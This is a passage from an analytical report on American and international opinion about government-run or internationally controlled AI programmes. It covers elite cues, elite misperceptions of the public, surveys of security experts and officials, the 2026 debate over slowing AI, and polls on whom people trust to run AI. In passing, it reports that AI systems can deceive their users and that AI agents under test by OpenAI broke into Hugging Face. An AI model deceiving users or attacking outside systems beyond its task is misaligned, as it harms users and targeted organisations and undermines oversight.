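Legislators, including some in Trump's own party, have been more sceptical than the 68% would suggest. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Angus King, an independent, said that nationwide coverage looked unlikely and asked "who is protected and who isn't?" *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the programme had relied for funding on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority party pass spending without the other side's votes. Reconciliation provided $24.4 billion in 2025, and the administration wanted nearly all of the next $17.5 billion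 to come the same way.

In November the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut the Golden Dome request to $9.4 billion, according to the Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*. The committee also warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme's success, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*. The smaller sum might be safer because it is in an ordinary spending bill and the Republicans lose control of both chambers in January. The Straits Times' *Trump’s US$1.5 trillion defence budget request set to be blocked by Democrats* lists Golden Dome among the plans at risk.

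### What a promise of safety adds, and when it fails

Protection is a more popular goal than prestige. Majorities usually supported missile defence when pollsters left out the price, while Apollo rarely had majority support. But this advantage can disappear once people think about money. When Harris mentioned billions of dollars, support for Reagan's laser defences was barely higher than support for the Moon landing when Gallup gave its price in 1961.

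Public support also depends on whether a programme protects the people who pay for it. Marttila & Kiley's respondents turned against a shield that would leave many of their cities unprotected, and voters today would face the same choice in King's question. An asteroid search avoids this problem because it protects everyone equally. Sentinel offered the Chicago suburbs real protection, but residents thought the base itself was the greater danger.

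The nuclear freeze's weakness was that it promised safety only if the Soviet Union also stopped building nuclear weapons, which American voters could not ensure. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) let voters imagine being safe whatever the Soviet Union decided, and this helped Reagan in the 1984 election even though none of it had been built.

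## What elites think about AI programmes, and how they misread the public

President Reagan decided to pursue missile defence, and when he defended it in public, many Americans came round to his view. The elites who will decide on AI programmes have the same influence over both policy and public opinion. They also have to guess what voters would accept, and research on foreign policy suggests that they often guess badly.

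### When the public follows its leaders

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people form most of their political opinions from what elites say. They receive messages from politicians and experts, mainly through the news, and those who follow politics closely receive the most. They accept a message unless they notice that it conflicts with their values, and noticing usually takes some political knowledge. When a pollster asks a question, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind first.

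Public opinion therefore depends largely on whether elites agree. If leaders of both parties support a policy, attentive voters hear little against it and become its strongest supporters. If the parties disagree, attentive voters accept only their own side's messages and end up further apart than people who ignore politics. Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders backed the war, better-informed Americans were more likely to support it, whether they were liberal or conservative. By 1970, prominent liberals had turned against it, and well-informed liberals and conservatives had moved far apart.

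A party leader's cue can even override a policy's content. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told some Republicans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. The endorsement moved both groups towards the position they were told he held, especially people who knew little about politics.

But people also judge policies for themselves. John Bullock (2011) gave participants detailed descriptions of a policy as well as the parties' positions on it, and found that the descriptions affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did. Republican opposition to local data centres also grew in 2026, even though Trump was promoting the AI industry. Politicians' cues will probably matter more for an AI inspectorate, because few residents can judge one on their own as they can a building site near their homes.

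### How foreign policy leaders misjudge the public

*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compares what American leaders think the public wants with what the public tells pollsters. It uses seven pairs of surveys conducted by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a research organisation, from 2004 to 2024. In each pair, a national sample of adults gave their views on foreign policy, and a separate group of leaders estimated how many Americans held those views. Altogether, 13,687 adults took part, along with 4,852 leaders from government agencies, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups.

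Leaders' average estimate of public opinion was close on only one of 24 questions, the one about using force to protect the oil supply. On the rest, they thought the public was less willing to engage with the world than it was. An average of 80% of leaders underestimated public support for outward-looking policies, such as joining the International Criminal Court, and 93% overestimated it for inward-looking ones, such as reducing the American commitment to NATO.

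The correlation between actual public support and the leaders' estimates of it was only 0.06, so they could hardly tell popular foreign policies from unpopular ones. In four studies of domestic issues, the same correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

An experiment in the 2018 surveys measured the error more precisely. Leaders and members of the public read about a hypothetical mission to drive an invading army out of an African country. Half of each group read that NATO supported the mission, and half that NATO opposed it. NATO's support made the mission 19 points more popular with the public, but leaders expected a difference of only four points. They underestimated public support by 43 points when NATO supported the mission and by 28 points when NATO opposed it. Members of the public also underestimated public support, but by about 15 points less, so the difficulty of estimating percentages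 can't explain the leaders' whole error.

Kertzer and colleagues consider two ways of guessing what other people think. In *projection*, we assume that they agree with us. In *stereotyping*, we rely on a general picture of the group they belong to. The researchers combine the two in an equation:

`Y = D × E + (1 − D) × S + ε`

`Y` is a leader's estimate of public support, `E` is the leader's own view, and `S` is the level of support the stereotype implies. `D` runs from 0 to 1 and measures how similar the leader thinks the public is to people like her. `ε` is random error.

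Suppose a diplomat fully supports an international AI inspectorate, so `E` is 100, but her stereotype of Americans implies that only 30% would agree. If she considers the public very similar to herself, with `D` at 0.8, she will estimate 86% support. If `D` is 0.2, she will estimate 44%. If true support were 65%, the first estimate would be 21 points too high and the second 21 points too low.

Politicians mostly assume that the public shares their views on domestic issues, but foreign policy leaders seem to rely on a stereotype of the public as isolationist. Even leaders who supported outward-looking policies underestimated how popular those policies were, and even leaders who opposed inward-looking policies overestimated their popularity. If leaders had mainly been projecting their own views, they would have made the opposite errors. Government experience and news habits made little difference,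 and the most educated leaders made the largest errors.

The researchers also found that leaders with a stronger isolationist stereotype made larger errors in the NATO experiment. This is weaker evidence, because they measured the stereotype with two other questions about what the public thinks. The result may partly reflect a tendency for people who guess low on one question to guess low on others.

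A leader who guesses low may also be allowing, from experience, for support to fall once people hear about a programme's costs and flaws, which is not the judgement the researchers had in mind. Support for missile defence fell by tens of points when pollsters mentioned its costs and flaws. But officials can overestimate how far support will fall. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Somalia in 1993, President Clinton's officials decided to withdraw because they expected the public to turn against the mission. Cori Dauber (2001) found that polls at the time showed more willingness to continue than the officials had assumed.

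The study covered only Americans, and most of the leaders in it did not make the final decisions. It also dealt with subjects such as trade, alliances and war rather than AI. But if the same stereotype applies to AI, officials will underestimate support for international control and may drop a proposal that most voters would accept. Truman's officials had a similarly crude impression of public opinion on the atomic bomb.

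### Who the surveyed elites are

Elites' attitudes may differ from the public's because of their demographics rather than their knowledge. In 2022 Joshua Kertzer analysed 162 treatments from experiments run on both elites and ordinary people, along with foreign policy surveys covering 43 years. The two groups reacted to the treatments more similarly than political scientists usually assume. Many of the differences in their attitudes arose because elites are more often male, older and highly educated.

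Three surveys asked elites about AI. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of people with experience of defence, intelligence and diplomacy, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (Brandt and Segal) reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American membership organisation and think tank. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) covers surveys of elected officials before and after the release of ChatGPT.

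| Survey | Respondents | Selection and support |
|---|---|---|
| IST, April to July 2026 | 111 national security practitioners, 87% with experience in the US government | 350 invitations through professional networks and referrals; supported by the Future of Life Institute |
| CFR, April to June 2026 | 362 foreign policy experts, of whom 237 completed every section | Emails to the council's members and to an international network of policy institutes |
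| Hatz and colleagues, 2022 and 2023 | 524 and 504 local officials | Elected officials of American counties, municipalities and townships |

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the IST study, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely. Its support doesn't make the results wrong, but the sample was probably more worried about AI than the average official. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their method may have attracted people who already considered AI an important policy issue.

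Among the CFR respondents who gave personal details, 84% were based in North America and 41% were at least 65. A younger panel would have produced a different forecast, since 61% of those aged 35 to 49 expected only a few countries or companies to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over.

### What they think of state-led and international programmes

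Neither 2026 survey directly asked whether the government should build advanced AI itself, but the IST respondents gave some indication of their views. Several disliked the idea of a "Manhattan Project" for AI because it would make the government more dependent on a few companies, and preferred that companies and officials share information. When all respondents chose which kind of AI developers should prioritise, only 10% picked general-purpose systems that act with a high degree of autonomy. Systems with only one of these two qualities got 28% each. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a race to AGI, but this group showed little enthusiasm for that goal.

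More than 60% of respondents to the CFR survey thought that nationalising a leading AI laboratory would leave fewer organisations able to build the most advanced systems. Respondents were not asked whether they wanted this outcome. A supporter of nationalisation could welcome it as a way to keep dangerous technology out of the wrong hands, while an opponent could fear the concentration of power.

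Among the IST respondents, 61% said the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% disagreed. But when they rated ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, international coordination came last, with 44% confident in it, compared with at least 74% for testing AI models. Practitioners who think this way might vote for an AI treaty but put their own staff and money into domestic testing.

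CFR's experts were also pessimistic. More than 80% expected rules on AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, and only 5% thought domestic institutions were keeping pace with the technology. The largest group thought a binding multilateral agreement would most likely begin with a US-China deal. And 43% expected a binding treaty to concentrate AI capabilities in fewer hands. Brandt and Segal suggest these respondents were thinking of treaties that limited the spread of nuclear weapons.

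The experts disagreed about whether the public could force governments to act. While 44% thought large protests against AI would produce more coherent rules, 35% expected them to have little effect. More of them, over 70%, expected a serious accident to bring rules closer together. Brandt and Segal's summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, concludes from this that an accident is "the most likely trigger for change". But the respondents had judged what an accident would do if it happened, not how likely one was.

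Some of the IST findings also sound stronger than they are. In the foreword, a retired general and the institute's chief executive write that a majority of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they consider acceptable. That majority was 61% of the 56 people who gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level, or about 34 of the 111 respondents. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both, so only about 25 clearly thought the risk was too high.

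Among the practitioners, 32% favoured safety, 29% favoured speed and 38% wanted a balance. The foreword also describes the group as leaning towards caution over speed, but the lead for safety was three or four people. In Quinnipiac's September poll, a large majority of the public wanted AI companies to stop or slow down. These practitioners seem more divided than the public, although the questions were too different for an exact comparison. However, 96% of them said that a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

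The local officials' survey is now mainly of historical interest. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of AI's effects but disagreed more about policy. 30% of officials felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought their local government was unlikely to face any in the next few years, but hundreds of local governments have since had to decide whether to allow data centres.

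These surveys reveal almost nothing about Chinese elites, whose consent an international programme would need. All the IST respondents were in the United States, and only 3% of the CFR respondents were in East Asia and the Pacific.

### How legislators come to a view

Many legislators know little about advanced AI. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prohibit superintelligence, has been briefing British politicians since 2024. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez, who led the briefings, describes 140 introductory meetings up to February 2026. Most were with members of the House of Commons or the House of Lords, and the rest with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She found that many of the lawmakers were surprised to learn that AI systems can deceive their users without being programmed to.

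ControlAI asked politicians to sign a statement that began by citing Nobel Prize winners, scientists and heads of AI companies who had warned about human extinction. Early on, members of Parliament and their staff told the campaigners that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". They had misjudged their colleagues, and more than 100 politicians signed.

The first ten signatures were the hardest to get. Support then grew steadily until 40 or 50 politicians had signed, when supporters began introducing their colleagues and growth sped up. A politician's party mattered less than, for example, a background in computing or an interest in environmental problems. If García Martínez is right, legislators rely on cues from people they trust, much as voters do, though the trusted person may be a colleague in another party.

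This is a campaigner's own account, with no comparison group of politicians who had not met ControlAI. Those who agreed to a meeting were probably more interested than those who refused. García Martínez acknowledges that support also grew because AI was advancing quickly and causing visible harm during these months. The statement asked only for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which the British government had already promised, so a signature is not evidence that a politician supports a ban on superintelligence.

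*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, counts 125 signatures by May 2026, including 93 from members of the two Houses of Parliament, about 6% of the membership. Roughly half the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. By contrast, the more than 10,000 emails that members of the public sent through ControlAI's website led to an estimated five to ten signatures. The writers, who declare the conflict of interest, belong to a group that works with ControlAI and took many of their figures from it.

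Most of these politicians do not run the government. British ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry over roughly the same period, and about one with ControlAI, according to the article. In meetings with the department responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. This imbalance may distort what ministers think the public wants. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues (2019) found that senior congressional staff who had more contact with business groups were worse at estimating their constituents' views.

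The blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* is a rough survey of public statements by members of the US Congress. It used one AI model to search for each member's statements and another to score them. The search found nothing substantial for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 seemed to take AGI seriously, and they were not concentrated in either party.

The post names 21 such members: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. Seven, including six Republicans, were worried mainly or only about losing to China. Representative Nancy Mace said that if the country fell behind, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Others feared the technology itself, so legislators who expect AGI are split in much the same way as worried voters.

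The author checked some of the results by hand but warns that the scores are noisy. A reader who works in policy pointed out that politicians' statements can differ from their beliefs and votes. The post is more useful for showing how few members had said much about AGI than for ranking them.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and that Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. A bipartisan group in the House introduced a bill that would let regulators restrict or shut down a dangerous AI system, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill*. Representative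 Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, spoke in its favour.

Hawley, Sanders, Ted Lieu and Moran were among the 21 members named in the blog post. The shock may therefore have given legislators already interested in AI a chance to act, rather than drawing in new ones. Four names are too few to be sure of this, and journalists are more likely to report on politicians already known for their views on AI.

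### The argument over slowing down in 2026

More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in the summer of 2026. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report, the signatories saw a "real risk" that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Legislators who doubt that an immediate slowdown is necessary could still agree to this more modest request.

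On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to help improve themselves. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to accepting outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with Amodei and promised to do the same. Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right".

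Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). In his view, a company can hold back a dangerous product without an agreement among competitors. Amodei would presumably reply that a company that waits alone may lose its place to a competitor that doesn't.

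Trump rejected a slowdown. In September, Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and later that month he promised never to "stifle" the technology, according to the Associated Press. The Pentagon made a more detailed, military case for speed in its AI strategy of January 2026, which stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend. On this view, a country takes a greater risk by falling behind its rivals than by using imperfectly aligned systems to stay ahead.

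On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Supporters of a slowdown could sign it as a first step and opponents as an alternative to regulation, so the signatures are weak evidence of what each company would accept in law.

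These disagreements give voters mixed cues. A Republican can hear Trump dismiss the need for restraint while Musk and Hawley warn about the dangers. If Zaller is right, attentive Republicans and Democrats will move much further apart only if their parties' leaders take clearly opposite sides. In September, YouGov found a gap between liberals and conservatives over AI and human extinction, which could be an early sign of such a split.

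Chinese officials have a different objection to Western proposals for controlling AI. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government supported cooperation on AI safety but opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. It also objected to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply of technology, a phrase that fits American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a new international organisation for AI cooperation.

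These statements came before the American debate of 2026, but they suggest how Beijing would judge an American-designed slowdown. If American companies paused while they were ahead and Washington kept its chip restrictions, Chinese officials could see the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. Amodei has long supported those restrictions, so his call for global cooperation may not persuade Beijing. Lifting the restrictions would make an agreement more attractive to China, but would alarm the members of Congress who worry most about losing the race.

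## Who the public would trust to run or control advanced AI

Pollsters have seldom asked the public who should carry out any agreement that leaders reach on the pace of AI. Polls that ask Americans directly whether their government should build advanced AI itself, or start a "Manhattan Project" for it, are hard to find, as are polls on public funding for AI safety research. Most surveys ask about regulation instead, but a person who wants the government to regulate AI companies may still object to it building or running its own AI systems.

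### The polls closest to the question

The best evidence on a control programme comes from a February 2024 survey of Americans by the Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland. The survey described an international treaty on large-scale AI. Member states would agree on safety rules, such as ensuring that people can always shut a system down, and a new agency would inspect their AI projects. After reading arguments for and against the treaty, 77% of respondents wanted the United States to work towards it, including 71% of Republicans, and 74% supported a new federal agency for AI.

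Pseudo-opinions are less of a problem here than in most polls, because all respondents learned what the agency would do and saw objections to it. Majorities found the objections convincing, though less so than the arguments in favour. But the proposal gave no budget, and respondents didn't have to choose between a treaty and national rules. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 poll, only 55% supported the much milder idea of coordinating standards with allied countries.

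There is less evidence on programmes to build AI. In the University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of October 2025, under half of Americans supported federal funding for research involving AI, but the question covered AI research of every kind. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an organisation that promotes American technological strength, found majority support for cooperating with other countries to develop AI. Such cooperation could mean anything from sharing data to running a joint laboratory.

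In a 2018 survey that also tested messages about an arms race, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked people whom they trusted to build AI. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reports that university researchers came first with 50%, just ahead of the US military with 49%. An international research organisation such as CERN came behind both. When asked about managing AI rather than building it, people trusted technology companies and non-governmental organisations more than the government, according to GovAI (2019).

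Many respondents evidently didn't think of the army as "the government". A Manhattan Project under military command might therefore have started with more public trust than one under a civilian department, at least in 2018. Few people had used an AI chatbot then, and companies have since lost much of their advantage.

### What RAND's respondents chose

Sargent and colleagues came closest to asking who should run the most advanced systems. They first asked how important it was for a "responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit organisation, to monitor and oversee AI that rivals or exceeds human abilities. On a scale from 0 to 10, 78% of respondents answered 6 or higher. This figure shows little about how people would react to a particular overseer, because the question's wording already described the overseer as responsible, which made oversight hard to object to.

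The next question was "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents chose one of seven answers: the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" or "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Among people who chose a form of governance, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. Private firms and the US government had moderate support.

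Those results imply that roughly a fifth of the sample or more chose "none of the above". If only 19% had, each partnership would have had less than 19%, and the two together less than 38%, which is not a majority of the remaining 81%. The lead for partnerships is also smaller once these people are included. If 30% rejected every option, for example, a bare majority of the rest would be about 35% of the public.

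The researchers asked about operating AI because they thought people would find that question easier to answer than an abstract one about governance. But someone can trust a company to run its own systems and still want a government inspector on site. A multinational partnership that operated AI would be a joint laboratory, so its popularity in this survey is weak evidence about how much people would support an inspectorate.

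### No opinion, or no trust?

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as the answer of people with no opinion. But someone could also choose it after considering every option and trusting none of them, or because they don't want anybody to build such systems. The question had no "not sure" option, so all these people had to give the same answer.

The researchers used a statistical analysis to estimate how people's other attitudes affected the odds of choosing each operator, meaning the chance of choosing it divided by the chance of choosing "none of the above". The table shows their main results, converted into the percentage change in these odds for each extra point on the 0 to 10 scale, with the other attitudes, age, income and sex held constant.

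| One point more on | Multinational partnership | Public-private partnership | Private firms | US government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of monitoring AI | +23% | No clear effect | −9% | +12% |
| Importance of US leadership in AI | +18% | +28% | +19% | +26% |
| Concern about Chinese leadership in AI | No clear effect | No clear effect | +11% | +14% |

People who cared more about American leadership were more likely to choose every kind of operator over "none of the above". This supports the researchers' view, since someone with little interest in AI might give leadership a low rating and then decline to choose. The first row seems to reflect distrust more than indifference, because people who attached more importance to monitoring AI were more likely to choose "none of the above" over private firms.

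Some respondents who chose "none of the above" probably had no opinion, while others probably didn't trust any of the options. Men and people in households earning over $50,000 were more likely than others to choose a partnership over "none of the above", but either explanation could account for this. A future survey could separate the two groups by offering both "not sure" and "I would not trust any of these".

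The effect of concern about China is larger than it looks in the table, because it accumulates with each point on the scale. The odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" were almost four times as high for someone at 10 as for someone at 0. The researchers infer that the US and China may have to reduce tensions before Americans will accept non-US institutions. This goes slightly beyond their results, because although people more worried about China were more likely to choose American operators, their worry had no clear effect on whether they preferred a multinational partnership to "none of the above".

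RAND's earlier report on the same survey, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), gave "a resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shared the White House's view of AI as a contest the country must win. It found that 72% rated American leadership at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership at 6 or higher. Yet the same people gave the US government only moderate support as an operator, which suggests that many Americans want their country to lead in AI without wanting their government to run it.

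### An experiment in seven countries

Instead of asking whom people trust, researchers can have them choose between whole proposals. In a *conjoint experiment*, the features of each proposal vary at random, which lets researchers estimate the effect of each feature on people's choices. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report one that they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, Britain, China, Germany, India, South Africa and the United States. Participants compared pairs of proposals for regulating AI, such as these:

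| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Who develops the regulation | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Each participant judged nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI at work, in policing and in warfare, choosing one proposal from each pair and rating both. A single choice can't show whether someone preferred Proposal 1 for its safety goal, the role it gives the government or its national level. But across about 128,000 pairs, safety appeared about equally often with each of the other features, so the researchers could compare how often people chose proposals aimed at safety with how often they chose those aimed at innovation.

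People chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but by only about three points each.

In roughly 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so the choice could not show whether people preferred safety or innovation. When the purposes differed, participants must have chosen the safety proposal about 60% of the time, well below the 81% of Americans who put safety ahead of innovation in Quinnipiac's poll. Participants in the experiment had other features to consider, and even the innovation proposals were a form of regulation. A proposal's stated aim may therefore matter less once people also see who would carry it out.

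The averages hide some large differences between countries.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Government or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
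| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leaning towards safety, possibly by chance | Government | National |

Respondents in the United States and China, the two countries whose consent an international programme would need most, did not share the preference for international rules. The Chinese result is less certain because participants may have been reluctant to tell a pollster that they preferred anything to national authority. Across all seven countries, support for international rules was strongest for warfare. Sponsors of an AI inspectorate might therefore win more support by presenting it as a way to control weapons than as a way to protect jobs.

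The preference for government authority may be weaker than the average suggests. Participants answered the questions on work, policing and warfare in random order. Compared with the first set they answered, their preference for government was four points stronger in the second and three points stronger in the third. Since the average gap was only about three points, they must have started with almost no preference. Many seem to have formed one during the survey, as people do with pseudo-opinions.

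In Lundgren and Tallberg's study, participants who had a high income, a high level of education and a managerial or professional job put less weight on safety and more on government authority than other participants did. The researchers call this group elites, but its members come from an online panel, and few are likely to have unusual influence over AI policy. The comparison was not part of the study's original plan, so it needs repeating.

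### Why the two studies seem to disagree

RAND's respondents liked multinational partnerships, while Americans in the conjoint experiment showed no clear preference for international rules. One reason is that RAND's majority combines support for multinational and public-private partnerships, and a public-private partnership can be entirely American. The questions were also about different things, since someone might be happy for several countries to run a laboratory together but want Congress to write the rules that apply at home.

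The table of odds suggests another reason. People who thought monitoring was important leaned towards multinational partnerships, while people who worried about China leaned towards American operators. If the two tendencies are about equally strong, their average will be close to zero, so the conjoint result could come from a divided public rather than an indifferent one.

Many people must feel both pressures. In RAND's sample, 78% rated monitoring at 6 or higher and 72% rated their concern about Chinese leadership that high, so at least half gave both ratings. These people could support an international body that seemed likely to restrain China, but turn against it if they came to think China would cheat, so leaders' cues may matter a great deal to them.

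### Trust in governments and companies

The AI company Anthropic (2026) commissioned a survey of almost 52,000 Americans aged 16 and over in late 2025. The survey asked whom they trusted to make decisions about the development and use of AI. Independent experts were trusted by 43%, the federal government and international bodies by 20% each, state and local governments by 19%, and AI companies by 15%.

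Anthropic supports mandatory independent testing of advanced AI, so the result for independent experts suits its policy, but it had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of companies like itself. Independent experts are not an organisation that could run a programme. Somebody would have to choose and pay them, and the public might trust a panel appointed by the White House no more than the White House itself.

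In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 61% of voters chose the states, Congress or the president to oversee AI. The poll listed these as separate options, so the technology industry was the most popular single choice.

When people have to choose between the government and the companies, they usually favour the government, but not always in large numbers. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 adults, taken during a public dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over the safety of a new AI model. Asked who should have the final say in disputes over AI safety, 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. When asked whom they trusted more to judge whether AI models were safe, 30% chose the government and 14% Anthropic.

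More than half the sample therefore chose neither the government nor Anthropic on the second question. Verasight's heading is correct that Americans trust the government twice as much as Anthropic, but it makes 30% sound like an endorsement. The difference between 49% and 30% suggests that some people want the government to have the last word even though they don't particularly trust its judgement.

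Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that people in Southeast Asia are the most likely to trust their own governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical. An international programme led by Western governments would therefore face sceptical voters at home from the start.

### Public ownership of AI companies

The most popular proposal for a public stake in AI is a public fund that owns shares in AI companies, which would not require the government to build anything. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would make the largest American AI companies transfer half their shares to such a fund. A Verasight poll that month found 69% support for the idea, including 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans.

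A random half of the respondents saw a version that named Sanders. Support in that group was 64% overall, five points lower than in the other group, and 48% among Republicans. A senator's name is an elite cue, so we would expect the larger fall among Republicans. But each group had only about 845 people, so the overall difference could be due to chance.

The question described a law requiring AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to "a fund owned by the American public". It did not mention the government, but Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026) reports that the bill would also give the government voting shares and seats on company boards. Revenue from the fund would pay for public goods and cash payments to citizens. The 69% is weak evidence of support for state control, because people who said yes may have been thinking of the cash rather than of officials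 voting on how a company develops AI.

The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* (2026) sets out the main objections. Critics consider the transfer a seizure of private property and warn that it would discourage investment and drive AI development abroad. Part of the case for the fund is that AI will destroy many jobs, which OpenAI's Sam Altman considers unlikely. Respondents might have been less enthusiastic if, like the Maryland group's respondents, they had read these arguments first.

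People are also more likely to support a proposal than to ask for it. In another Verasight survey that month, reported in *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), people could tick any number of AI policies that they would ask politicians to adopt. Only 39.9% ticked the most popular one, a tax on AI that would pay for a dividend. This was a different policy, so the two percentages can't show exactly how much the question format matters.

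OpenAI has proposed a milder alternative in which companies would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Fortune reports that this design is meant to avoid costing taxpayers money or requiring Congress to fund it, although the government would probably need Congress's permission to own the shares. Such a fund could give the public a share of the profits from AI without any say in its development. Sanders's version would be much closer to a state programme, since half the voting shares could let the government block almost any decision.

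### Whether distrust limits the state more than companies

A company can build advanced AI even if only 15% of the public trusts it, because it mainly needs money from investors and customers. A government programme usually needs Congress to approve its budget every year, and legislators who dislike it can point to public distrust as a reason to cut it. The same level of distrust would therefore probably restrict a state programme more than a private one. Distrust affects companies more when they need something from voters directly, such as permission to build a data centre.

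People can support a control programme without much trust in the government. In Anthropic's survey, 71% wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, but only 20% trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear relationship between trust in government and support for regulating AI. In their experiment, even the less popular kinds of regulation had average ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so many people would probably accept a regulator that was not their first choice.

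The evidence is less reassuring for stricter controls, since Bullock and colleagues found more support for slowdowns and bans among people who trusted the government. Mild regulation may appeal even to people who distrust the government because it restrains companies they trust less. A ban would give officials much more power over what others can do, so trust in them could matter more.

Distrust is a larger problem for a programme that builds AI than for one that inspects it, because a government that built its own AI would be checking its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission had the same conflict over reactors. Independent inspectors with the power to stop the work might make a state AI laboratory more acceptable, especially if another body appointed them.

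The public might also trust a popular agency more than the government as a whole. But NASA, for instance, earned its reputation over decades, mostly on missions that posed little danger to the public, and a new AI agency would have no such record.

Trust in the government also depends on who is in office. With Trump as president, 38% of Republicans in Verasight's survey trusted the government more than Anthropic to judge AI safety, compared with 30% of all adults. A ten-year programme would outlast any president, so its early supporters would have to accept that someone they distrust might later control it.
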